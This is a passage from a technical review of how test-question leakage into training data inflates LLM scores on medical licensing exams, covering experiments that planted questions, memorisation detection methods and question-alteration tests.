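What a model can gain depends on the form in which it met the question. Take the Japanese item about a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has almost no amniotic fluid, where the answer is that the fetus has underdeveloped kidneys:

| Kind of exposure | Text in the training data | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | The item and its five choices | The wording, but not the answer |
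| Question with answer | The same item, followed by "c" | The answer to this item |
| Close paraphrase | A quiz question about a woman at 31 weeks with very little fluid, with the same answer | The answer to this item, if the model recognizes the similarity |
| Ordinary medical text | A textbook passage explaining that most amniotic fluid is fetal urine | A fact that helps with many questions |

Exposure that includes the answer is generally the most serious, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), because the model can memorize the question and answer as a pair. It also seems to be the most common kind. Xu and colleagues searched large public collections of web text for questions from 24 test sets. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared in the collection. Of the questions they sampled from MMLU,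 a general test with several medical subjects, 27.7% were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection that ends in 2022. Across all test sets, 83% of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline appeared with the answer in the same format, 2% with the answer in ordinary prose and 11% without it. In a single unfiltered crawl from early 2025, the share without an answer was 30%.

A model can see an answer in training, and even store it, without using it on the exam. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a distinction that earlier work drew between memorization, where the model has stored the item, and exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer.

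### Why studying is legitimate, and where the border lies

An examination score is useful because it predicts performance on the many other questions that the examiners could have asked. If a model has learned from a textbook where amniotic fluid comes from, it will do better on an item that asks this and on others about the same subject, so the prediction still holds, but if it has memorized only that the answer is "c", it will do better on that one item.

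Human candidates also practise on past papers, but they then sit a new one. A model trained on the papers from 2018 to 2022 can likewise be fairly tested on the 2023 examination, but its scores on the five older papers no longer have their usual meaning. *CleanScore* provides some support for this distinction. Its measure of contamination rose to 0.187 for models trained on the test questions, but stayed near zero (−0.012) for models trained only on the practice questions that came with the same test sets.

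The border is less clear when a company prepares a model for a particular test without copying the test's questions. OpenAI included practice questions from two mathematics test sets, MATH and GSM-8K, in GPT-4's training data. It disclosed this and advised readers to treat the GSM-8K score as falling between that of a model new to the test and that of a model trained specifically for it.

*MedLLM* (2026) shows how the same problem arises with ordinary medical text. Its developers trained a medical model with under a billion parameters on web text selected for its similarity to medical test sets, including MedQA. They found no exact copies of the questions, and a search for shared runs of 20 words flagged 22 passages, all common biomedical phrases. They acknowledge that the selected text might still supply answers without copying any of the test text, but argue that it didn't, because the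 model's scores on MedQA and MedMCQA stayed close to guessing. This is reasonable evidence about that model but weak evidence about a larger one, which might learn far more from the same text.

### How much leaked questions add to a score

A simple formula connects the share of leaked questions to the total:

observed score = c·s + (1 − c)·u

If the leaked items are as hard as the others, the leak raises the model's score by c × (s − u), where c is the share of items that leaked, s is the model's accuracy on those items, and u is its accuracy on items it has not seen. Without the leak, the model would have scored u.

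Suppose 30% of the items leaked. A model that gets 80% of unseen items and 98% of leaked ones right will score 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 80 = 85.4%, which is 5.4 points too high. A stronger model that gets 95% of unseen items and 99% of leaked ones right will score 96.2%, only 1.2 points too high. On a 400-item paper, the leak adds about 22 correct answers for the weaker model and 5 for the stronger one.

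Leakage therefore mattered more for the models of 2023 than it does for the best current ones, at least in determining whether a model passes. GPT-4 earned 79% of the points on the 2023 Japanese exam. If leaked items had carried 30% of the available points and GPT-4 had scored 98% on them, it would have scored only 71% on the rest. Even 1.2 points can matter for ranking current models, because the leading scores are so close.

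On the MKSAP test, GPT-4 got 73.0% of the 200 matched questions right and 75.1% of the other 880, which combine to the reported 74.7%. OpenAI concluded from this and similar comparisons that leakage had very little effect on its examination results. But with only 200 matched questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 points worse on the matched questions to 5 points better. The data are therefore compatible with no gain, or with leakage raising the total score by up to about one point. The matched questions may also have been harder, which would hide a gain.

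Comparing the two groups is still better than looking at the leaked share alone. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four open-weight base models, which have not yet had their final training as assistants. It counted a question as leaked if a model wrote it out in full, with the correct answer, without being shown any of it in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 6.9% of MMLU and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, the model's average over 20 test sets fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four.

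Much of that fall comes from the marking rule. On OpenBookQA, the model's score dropped from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions had not leaked, so it got about 97% of those right, compared with about 99% of the leaked ones. By the mixture formula, the leak accounts for a little over one point of the 84-point drop. The true figure could be higher, because the model may have memorized other questions that it did not write out.

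### Experiments that planted test questions

The surest way to measure the effect is to train two models that differ only in whether their data include the test questions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from scratch. On a reading test scored by overlap with the correct answer, the clean model, which had seen no test data, scored 9.1. A model that had seen the passages and questions scored 9.8, and one that had also seen the answers scored 11.5. Scores rose with more copies of the test data, up to about ten, but with twenty copies some fell below those of the clean model. We can learn little about MMLU from this experiment, because every version of the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

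The format of the leaked text also affects scores. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), a model trained without leaked questions gave exactly the right answer to 42% of the questions in the same reading test. Training on leaked questions in their original format raised this to about 53%, and training on reformatted ones raised it to 48%.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) measured how the gain from having test questions in the training text depends on scale. For a model with 124 million parameters, four copies of each question in 7 billion tokens of training text added 5 percentage points. The gain grew with the size of the model and shrank as the amount of other text increased. When the researchers increased both in proportion, a single copy could still add as much as 3 points. Current commercial models have far more parameters and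 training text, which have opposite effects on the gain, so these figures can't be applied to them directly.

The score advantage from leaked questions can also fade as training continues on other text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found this after planting answers from seven test sets, although the advantage from questions repeated 144 times was still detectable after five times the usual amount of data for a model of that size. An exam paper is therefore a greater risk if many websites copy it or if it appears late in training.

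*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the effect of leaking test questions into a late stage of training. The researchers took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model, and trained it further on about 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six complete test sets, mostly in mathematics and science. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 ordinary examples alone. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples raised the average more than the leaked questions did, to 61.2%.

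*First, do NOHARM* includes an experiment of this kind, using medical cases that ask for a written treatment plan rather than a multiple-choice answer. The researchers published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private, then trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small open-weight medical model, on 330 examples from the public portion. The model scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the commercial and open models in the main study showed this pattern. The experiment shows that a medical model can memorize published cases with very little training. It doesn't estimate the effect of an accidental leak, because the researchers included the cases deliberately and repeated them four times.

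Leakage may do less harm to comparisons between models than to the scores themselves. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) used 74 deliberately trained versions of Llama 2 to calibrate a test for leakage, then applied it to 47 public models and found that leakage raised scores but rarely changed rankings. If all the models have seen much the same web pages, all their scores rise. But a claim that a model passed a licensing examination depends on its own score, which is inflated even if the other models' scores are too.

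### What companies disclose

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows what a company can disclose about a closed model without publishing its data. For each examination, it gives the share of questions that matched the training data and the scores with and without them. OpenAI acknowledges that the search could miss slightly altered questions and ignored the answers, so a match does not show whether the training data included the answer. OpenAI did not check the data from the last stage of training, which it considered too small to be likely to contain any particular question.

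Public web collections are a poor substitute for a developer's own report of which test questions were in its training data. OpenAI estimated that about 0.6% of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data, while Xu and colleagues found 27.7% of it in DCLM-baseline. The two teams used different matching rules, and OpenAI may have filtered its data or collected different pages. Finding a licensing exam paper on the web therefore shows that a company could have trained on it, but not that it did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for developers to routinely report how they removed test questions and to publish scores adjusted for any that remained.

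The EU's AI Act requires a company that has released a general-purpose model in the EU since August 2025 to publish a summary of its training content. Companies with older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, companies name the large public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most text (the top 10% for a large company), and state whether they trained on their users' conversations.

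The template does not require a list of individual pages or files, and it has no question about removing test items. MedQA's test portion is far too small to count as a large dataset. The Japanese health ministry's domain could appear in a summary because the ministry publishes a great deal of text. A researcher would then know that the company had collected pages from the site, but not whether those pages included the 2023 examination paper, whether the paper passed the company's filters, or whether the training data also included the answers.

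## Looking for signs that a model has memorised the questions

Companies rarely disclose which examination questions were in a model's training data, so outsiders have to infer this from the model's behaviour. Most tests check whether a model can reproduce or recognise the exact wording of a question. The results are hard to interpret because a capable model can often guess part of a question that was not in its training data. Each test therefore needs an estimate of how well the model would do by guessing alone.

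### Completing the second half of a question

Nori and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 official practice questions for the USMLE, also tested whether it had memorized them. They call their method the memorization effects Levenshtein detector, or MELD:

1. Split a question in half and give the model the first half, with the temperature at 0.
2. Let the model generate as many tokens as the real second half contains.
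3. Count the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's text into the real text. This count is the Levenshtein distance.
4. Divide the distance by its largest possible value and subtract the result from one. A similarity of at least 0.95 is a near-exact match.
5. Report the share of questions in the dataset that produce a near-exact match.

For example, turning "anemia" into "anaemia" takes one insertion, and the largest possible distance is seven, so the similarity is 1 − 1/7, or 86%. The pseudocode in the same paper uses a different formula, which divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the two texts. That formula gives 92% for this pair, so anyone repeating the test should state which one they used.

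GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading questions about Wikipedia articles, 17% of the time with 99% overlap. It did not reproduce any USMLE practice questions with even 50% overlap.

Nori and colleagues write that MELD has "high precision but unknown recall". A match is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the text, but nobody knows what share of leaked questions the test detects, so the lack of a match does not show that GPT-4 had never seen the questions. The researchers state this limit clearly, but their conclusion that GPT-4 had probably not trained on the official material goes further than the test can support.

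The share of practice questions that could have leaked depends heavily on the test's recall, which is the proportion of leaked questions it catches. With no matches among 2,549 questions, the true match rate is probably below roughly 0.12%. The test's recall on SQuAD was 17%, assuming all of SQuAD was in the training data. At that recall, at most 0.7% of the practice questions had leaked, but at a recall of 1%, up to 12% could have leaked. A low recall is plausible for examination questions, because far fewer websites copy them than copy Wikipedia, and models memorise text better when it appears often in their training data.

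Partial matches are harder to judge, because medical writing is full of stock phrases. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis from hospital records, includes a control for this. The researchers cut radiology reports in the middle of the findings, had each model continue them, and compared each continuation with the real ending and, as the control, with another report drawn at random. Continuations from two proprietary models shared a few ten-token runs with the real text and none with the random report. The longest match was twelve tokens, which an ordinary reporting template could explain.

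The choice of threshold matters too. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) flags a question if any stretch of the model's output is at least 50% similar to it, a much looser rule than 95%. Seven models had median similarities of about 20% to 24% on the paper's own questions. The paper cites earlier work that found many scores above 50% on MMLU, MedQA and MedMCQA. This suggests that models have memorised parts of these older public datasets, but a similarity just above 50% is weak evidence that a model has memorised any particular question.

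The newest completion test on medical examination questions found little sign of memorisation. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the first half of each of 180 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. In one prompt they named the dataset and asked for the exact ending, and in the other they described the text only as a medical examination question. A model that had memorised the dataset should do better when given its name. They scored the endings with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. The average was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it.

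Near-verbatim endings appeared in only 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it. Some of these may have matched by chance, because 13 shared words in a row were enough to count, and the stock phrases that end many examination questions can be that long.

### Picking out the original wording

A model may recognize a text that it cannot write out. It may also refuse to write out a text because its developer trained it not to reproduce copyrighted material, which is less of a problem if it only has to answer with a letter. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) therefore uses a multiple-choice test. The model receives the original question and three versions in which another model has replaced some words with synonyms. It has to pick the one that appears in the named dataset or choose a fifth option, "none of the provided options". If the original begins "A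 57-year-old man collapses in a manhole", an altered version might begin "A 57-year-old man faints in a manhole". The meaning is the same, so only a memory of the wording should help.

Models also tend to prefer certain positions in a list, whatever the text there. Golchin and Surdeanu correct for this in three steps:

1. Give the model a quiz in which all four texts are altered versions, so that no answer is right. Note which positions it picks less often than chance.
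2. Put the original in one of these unpopular positions and give the quiz again. Repeat for each unpopular position.
3. Take the highest share of correct picks as the maximum level of contamination. For the minimum, subtract the share that the model would have picked anyway.

The formula for the minimum is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of correct picks in the best run, and pₑ is how often the model picked the same position when no answer was right. Suppose a model picks B 8% of the time in the first quiz and 31% of the time when B holds the original. The maximum is 31%, and the minimum is (0.31 − 0.08)/0.92, or 25%.

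In June 2026, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, applied the quiz to the final examinations that Polish graduates in medicine and dentistry must pass. They used 200 questions from each of three spring editions. These are the minimum and maximum for each model, in percent:

| Edition | Llama 3.3 70B | Bielik-11B | PLLuM-12B | MedGemma-27B | Meditron3-70B | Qwen3.5-35B |
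|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 17.5–18.0 | 17.0–24.5 | 13.5–19.0 | 6.6–15.5 | 9.5–9.5 | 8.6–9.5 |
| 2020 | 18.5–19.0 | 13.5–19.0 | 10.4–26.5 | 3.3–12.0 | 10.5–12.5 | 5.5–6.0 |
| 2026 | 13.5–18.0 | 12.5–23.5 | 18.0–20.0 | 4.7–9.5 | 11.0–13.0 | 9.6–10.5 |

Lasik and colleagues chose the 2026 edition because it could not have leaked into the models' training data. If the quiz measured only memory, the scores for that edition should be close to zero, but they are about as high as those for 2015 and 2020. Llama 3.3 70B came out more than a year before the 2026 examination, yet its estimated contamination on the quiz is still 13.5% or more.

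The quiz also detects something other than memory. This may be because the original wording reads more naturally than a version with synonyms swapped in. Most of the maximum scores are also no higher than the 20% a model would get by picking at random among five options.

Lasik and colleagues conclude that contamination was limited, but their figures show only that the models recognized the old exam papers about as well as one they could not have seen. With 200 questions, a score of 18% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the quiz could miss a modest leak. MedGemma's maximum score fell from 15.5% for 2015 to 9.5% for 2026, as one would expect if some of the older questions had leaked, but a fall of that size could easily be chance.

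*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) applies the same quiz to Poland's specialist examinations and reports negligible contamination. Another weakness of the quiz, according to the paper, is that its original prompt names the dataset. The name may help a model recall the dataset, but a newly compiled set of examination questions has no well-known name.

Lasik and colleagues also checked whether the questions were on the open web. The official site puts a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, in front of its examination papers. The team took the autumn 2023 papers, searched for each question without its answer, and had a language model read the best result for the general medical examination. Of the 194 pages it read, 169 contained the same question or an equivalent one, but only 36 contained the correct answer. Many were pages on paid study sites that show the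 question but hide the answer from non-subscribers. Some of the pages with answers were on free flashcard sites. For the specialist examination, which fewer people take, the team found no page with both a question and its answer.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a general toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses a similar search. It does not flag a question when the pages it finds contain only the knowledge needed to answer it. This kind of search can show that a model may have been exposed to a question, but not that the model memorised it. In the Polish case, most of the general examination's questions were easy to find online, yet the quiz gave no clear sign that models had memorised the older ones.

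### Rebuilding a question from its choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models only the four answer choices of each question, told them whether it came from a licensing or an entrance examination, and asked them to write the question. The test covered 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each attempt asked the same thing as the original.

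The strongest models rebuilt about one question in four. The researchers then compared each model's ordinary multiple-choice accuracy on the questions it had rebuilt with its accuracy on the rest:

| Model | Questions rebuilt | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
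| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.2% | 93.6% | 87.3% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20.9% | 89.8% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.3% | 88.7% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 15.5% | 86.8% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 13.8% | 88.7% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
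| Ministral 8B | 11.1% | 79.6% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 62.8% |

Every model did better on the questions it could rebuild, by 7.4 points on average. But these were a minority, and removing them lowers each model's score by only 0.8 to 1.8 points. This drop would be the whole effect of the leak on the score if the rebuilt questions were exactly the leaked ones and no easier than the others, but neither condition is likely to hold. A model may fail to rebuild some questions it trained on and rebuild others it has never seen.

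One question that Nori and colleagues print illustrates the second possibility. Its choices include a chemical toxin, interstitial cystitis, malacoplakia, schistosomiasis and vesicoureteral reflux. Most of these affect the bladder or the urinary tract, and schistosomiasis is a parasitic infection common in Africa. A doctor who saw only the choices might correctly guess that the question describes someone with blood in the urine who has lived in Africa.

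Several of Nananukul and Kejriwal's own checks suggest that inference of this kind explains most of the successes. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of the accepted attempts. Both rated 107 as something a model could infer from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found an attempt that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original question. This evidence is weakened by the prompt, which told the models to write a minimal question and not to invent details about the patient, so a model that remembered the patient's age and blood pressure could easily have left them out.

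The wording supports the same conclusion. Accepted attempts recovered on average only 18.5% of the original question's words, with rare words given more weight. Rejected attempts recovered 10.9%, and the overlap between an attempt and an unrelated question was 5.6%. The accepted attempts therefore matched the question's subject much more closely than its text.

The most useful check compares different models on the same question. If memory raised the scores, models that could rebuild a question should answer it correctly more often than models that could not, but there was no measurable difference (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). The 7.4-point gap probably arises because some questions are easier both to rebuild and to answer. More capable models should also be better at both tasks, which probably explains the strong correlation (0.87) between a model's rebuilding rate and its accuracy.

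The results also depend on the judge. It accepted 119 of 120 full paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 deliberately mismatched pairs, but these were easy cases. On a harder set, with short restatements and similar questions, it agreed with Claude Opus 5.5 on 93.3% of pairs and was more likely to reject a true match than to accept a false one. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts in another part of the study, but none on rebuilt questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal used newly written questions to check the judge, but did not measure how often a model could rebuild such questions, which it cannot have seen. That would have been the most direct way to estimate the effect of inference.

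Without that kind of baseline, a test can produce alarming figures. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had six models fill in missing parts of 513 MMLU questions. One task hid a single word of the question, and the other hid one of the wrong choices. They counted a question as contaminated if the model supplied the exact word or at least half of the tokens in the missing choice, and flagged 72.5% of the questions on average.

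Nananukul and Kejriwal compared the models' performance at filling in a missing word with random picks from the whole vocabulary, which would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts. But anyone can complete "a man comes to the emergency ___" without having seen the question, and a missing answer choice can often be guessed from the other three. Reproducing a wrong choice word for word is better evidence of memorisation, and the models did that for 14.2% of the questions. In an earlier experiment they cite, GPT-4 did so for 57%.

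### Tests that use token probabilities

A researcher can look for signs of memorisation without having the model write anything, by using the probability that the model assigns to every token of the question. APIs for closed models usually give probabilities only for the tokens that the model generates, if they give any, so these tests mostly work on open-weight models.

One such score is Min-K%++. For each token in the question, the researcher calculates

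z = (log p − μ) / σ

where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities across all the tokens it could have chosen. The score for the question is the average of the lowest z values, for example the lowest 20%. New text usually contains a few words that surprise the model. If even the most surprising words in a question score well, the model may have seen it before.

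Another method uses the order of the questions in a public dataset to test whether a model has seen the file. A model that has never seen it should not tend to assign a higher probability to the published order than to any other. The researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to the dataset in its published order, then shuffles the questions 10,000 times and repeats the calculation for each shuffled version. If m of the shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is (1 + m)/10,001. With m = 4, for example, it is 0.0005.

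Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tried both methods in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, using four open models that accept images and three public sets of questions about medical images. With Min-K%++, they compared each model's score on a question with the median score of the other models, and checked whether different models had the same 25 highest-scoring questions. On one dataset, SLAKE-En, both comparisons seemed to reveal memorisation.

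The researchers then added BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that is very unlikely to have trained on medical image questions, and it produced the same signals. This is probably because models differ in how they spread their probabilities. If one model in a small group has unusually low scores throughout, it pulls down the median and makes the others look as if they memorized the questions. Xu, Wu and Ryu therefore warn against using either comparison as evidence of leakage without an outside model as a control.

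The order test did better, but it also needed the control, BLIP-2. LLaVA-OneVision seemed to give a higher probability to the published order of a pathology dataset than to shuffled orders (p = 0.002), but so did BLIP-2. The dataset groups its questions by the slide they come from, so neighbouring questions help to predict each other even for a model that has never seen the file. On SLAKE-En, Qwen2.5-VL gave a higher probability to the published order (p = 0.0005) and BLIP-2 did not (p = 0.31), which is reasonable evidence that Qwen2.5-VL had trained on the file. A researcher could run the order test on a licensing examination with an open-weight model, but examination papers also group related items, such as several about one patient.

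Token probabilities also work best when contamination is heavy. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) compared several measures of memorization and found them nearly perfect at identifying heavily contaminated questions but poor at low levels of contamination. They would probably miss an examination paper that appeared once or twice in the training data.

### Agreement with a wrong answer key

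Some published answer keys contain mistakes. A model that works out its answers should usually differ from the key on these items, so one that gives the key's wrong answer may have memorised the key. This evidence has an advantage over the other tests because it concerns the answer and not just the wording of the question.

A corrected answer key could supply the items for a test of memorisation. Outside medicine, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, revised the key of a public test that asks which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. They changed 211 answers after three professional lexicographers reviewed the doubtful items. They wanted to stop mistakes in the key from distorting the ranking of models, not to detect memorisation, but a model that repeated memorised answers from the old key would lose accuracy on the changed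 items under the corrected one.

The closest work in medicine is Nananukul and Kejriwal's check of their answer keys, which they did not design as a test of memory either. All twelve models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions in the full study, which also included a fourth dataset, PubMedQA. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the key's. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the keys and found fault with 65 of the 107, rating 18 as plainly wrong and most of the others as ambiguous or as having a second defensible answer.

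The models contradicted many faulty keys, but this doesn't rule out their having memorised the keys, because the researchers selected only questions on which every model disagreed with the key. Agreement with a wrong key would show up among the 1,448 questions that all twelve models were marked as answering correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed a random 60 of those and found no faulty keys. With a sample of that size, up to about 5% of the 1,448 keys, or about 70, could still be faulty.

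A proper test would start from a list of items whose keys doctors have judged to be wrong without seeing any model's answers. If a is the share of these items on which the model picks the key's wrong answer, and g is the share on which it would do so without having seen the key, then the estimated share of memorized keys is (a − g)/(1 − g), the same correction as in the contamination quiz. For example, if a model picks the key's wrong answer on 28 of 100 items and would have done so on 10 anyway, the estimate is 20%.

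The value of g is hard to estimate because an answer key may be wrong after following an outdated textbook, and a model trained on the same textbook will make the same mistake without having seen the examination. National examinations also provide few questions with wrong keys, because the organizers correct or drop faulty questions, as Japan's health ministry does. Older collections compiled by researchers are more promising. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors.

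### From a test result to points on the score

A convincing positive result shows that a model trained on text containing the question, but not that the text included the answer or that the model needed it. GPT-4, for example, did no better on the medical questions that OpenAI had matched to its training data than on the others in the same set. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) reports that models did worse on questions they had memorised than on others. The memorised questions may have been harder, but the finding shows why the share of memorised questions does not measure how much memorisation raised the score.

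In the mixture formula, the number of points a model gains from memorisation depends on the share of questions it has memorised and on how much better it does on those than on unseen ones. Even a perfect measurement of the share is therefore not enough to calculate the gain, which is zero if the model has memorised only the wording of the questions.

A negative result doesn't show that earlier exposure to the questions had no effect on the model's score. The model may have learned the answers from a translation or a paraphrase, in which case it might show no sign of having memorised the original text. *EarlyDx* points out more generally that no test based only on a model's outputs can rule out training that influenced its answers without leaving text it can recite.

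A negative result is stronger evidence if the same test detects memorisation in comparable text that was certainly in the model's training data. SQuAD was a poor comparison for the USMLE questions because its source material is so widely copied. An old examination paper reproduced on a few websites would be a better comparison, but with a closed model the researcher would still have to guess whether the company had trained on it.

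## What happens when the questions are altered

If a model's score depends on remembering the wording of the questions, changing the wording while keeping the medical content the same should lower the score. Researchers can run this test on any model that returns an answer, including a closed one, and measure the change in points. But an alteration can also lower the score for reasons unrelated to memory.

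Lasik and colleagues print one question from a Polish medical examination both in its original form and with the correct answer replaced. A researcher could also paraphrase the question or reorder its choices:

| Form | Question | Choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An elderly man with lung disease has a hernia through the back wall of the inguinal canal, with the inferior epigastric vessels on its outer side. What kind is it? | A oblique inguinal, B scrotal, C direct inguinal, D femoral, E spigelian | C |
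| Paraphrased | Which hernia leaves the abdomen on the inner side of the inferior epigastric vessels, through the fascia behind the inguinal canal? | As in the original | C |
| Reordered | As in the original | A femoral, B direct inguinal, C spigelian, D oblique inguinal, E scrotal | B |
| Correct answer replaced | As in the original | A oblique inguinal, B scrotal, C none of the answers is correct, D femoral, E spigelian | C |

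A model that has memorized only the letter C will get the question wrong when the answer choices are reordered. It will get the question right when the correct answer is replaced with a new one, because the new answer has the same letter. A model that has memorized the words "direct inguinal hernia" can still find them when the choices are reordered. The alterations therefore test different kinds of memory, and some barely test memory.

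### Paraphrasing and reordering

Reddy M and Karmakar tested six models on 100 MMLU questions in six subjects and on two rewritten versions of each question. None of the subjects was medical, and the closest was high-school biology. GPT-4o wrote both versions, one in entirely different words and one that described key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

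The drop in average score on the indirect paraphrases is weak evidence of memorization. GPT-4o, which wrote them, scored 8.9 points higher on them than on the original questions, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 13.6 points lower. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the originals right, close to blind guessing, which suggests a fault in the prompt or in extracting its answers. The paper also gives two different averages for the originals, 61.5% and 66.0%, so the drop is either 7.0 or 11.5 points. Scores would also fall if GPT-4o changed the meaning of some questions when it rewrote them.

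Reddy M and Karmakar point out that law and ethics had the largest drops, at 19.8 points each, and link this to how often such questions appear on the web. But the high rates they cite are for other subjects, such as accounting and philosophy, and each subject in the paraphrase test had only about 17 questions.

Reordering the answer choices has little effect on the accuracy of current models. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) reports results on 15 datasets. For the four language models in its main comparison, reordering changed average accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.4 points. Memorized answer letters therefore can't explain much of those models' scores, but the models could still have memorized the text of the answers.

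### Replacing the correct answer

The best-known alteration in medicine comes from *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the correct choice in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new choice was correct, and 68 questions passed. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of the 68, about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually resolves by itself, so the original answer was "Reassurance".

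Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, reasoning step by step:

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

These figures come from the article's table. Its text gives different losses for three of the models (23 questions for Claude, 25 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-4o), so the ranking of those three is uncertain. The endpoints of the published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests that Bedi and colleagues calculated them on 74 questions instead of 68.

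Bedi and colleagues argue that a model reasoning through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. They interpret the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns. Bedi told Dolan it was like a student "who aces practice tests but fails when the questions are worded differently".

The results show that the models were less reliable than their original scores suggested, but they are much weaker evidence that the models had memorized the questions. A model that had memorized "Reassurance" as the answer could choose "None of the other answers" when that option was missing, so memorization should help with the altered version. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the fewest points, perhaps because they compared their conclusion with each choice.

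The altered item may also be less clear than the original. Many medical questions ask for the most appropriate next step. When that step is removed from the options, a model may choose the second best because it reads the question as asking for the best available option. A third of the 100 altered questions did not make it into the final set, which shows that a simple replacement often fails to produce a usable item.

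### A preference for or against "none"

Lasik and colleagues made the same replacement on a much larger scale, selecting suitable questions with automatic filters. On the English version of Poland's final medical examination, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 82.6% to 14.1%. Blind guessing among five choices would give 20%, so the model was avoiding "none of the answers is correct" rather than just guessing without the familiar answer.

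The same model kept far more of its score in the American test, where it got 42.6% of the altered questions right. The two tests differed in method as well as in questions. Bedi and colleagues had the models reason before answering, while Lasik and colleagues told them to give only the answer and, where possible, restricted the output to permitted tokens. Much of the 68-point drop may therefore have occurred because the model had little opportunity to work out that no choice fitted.

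A model can instead favor "none". MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model, scored 33.5% on the original Polish-language questions and 61.0% on the altered ones. Lasik and colleagues attribute the gain to the model picking "none" too often. Since "none" is correct in every altered item, a program that always chose it would score 100%.

A fair test therefore has to include questions where "none of the options is correct" is the wrong answer. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), which tests models on questions about clinical images, uses two versions of each question, one that adds this option alongside the right answer and one that replaces the right answer with it. A drop in accuracy on the first version means that the extra option distracts the model, while a drop only on the second means that the model fails to detect when none of the other options is correct.

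*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) mixes intact MedQA questions with others that have no correct choice, and allows the models to abstain. On average, the models still picked an answer on about 70% of the questions with no correct choice. Adding a safety instruction reduced this to 48%. For four of the five models, the instruction lowered accuracy on the intact questions by only 1.0 point, averaged over MedQA and a similar African dataset. Changing the prompt cannot remove anything a model has memorized, so at least part of the original failure came from how the models interpreted the task.

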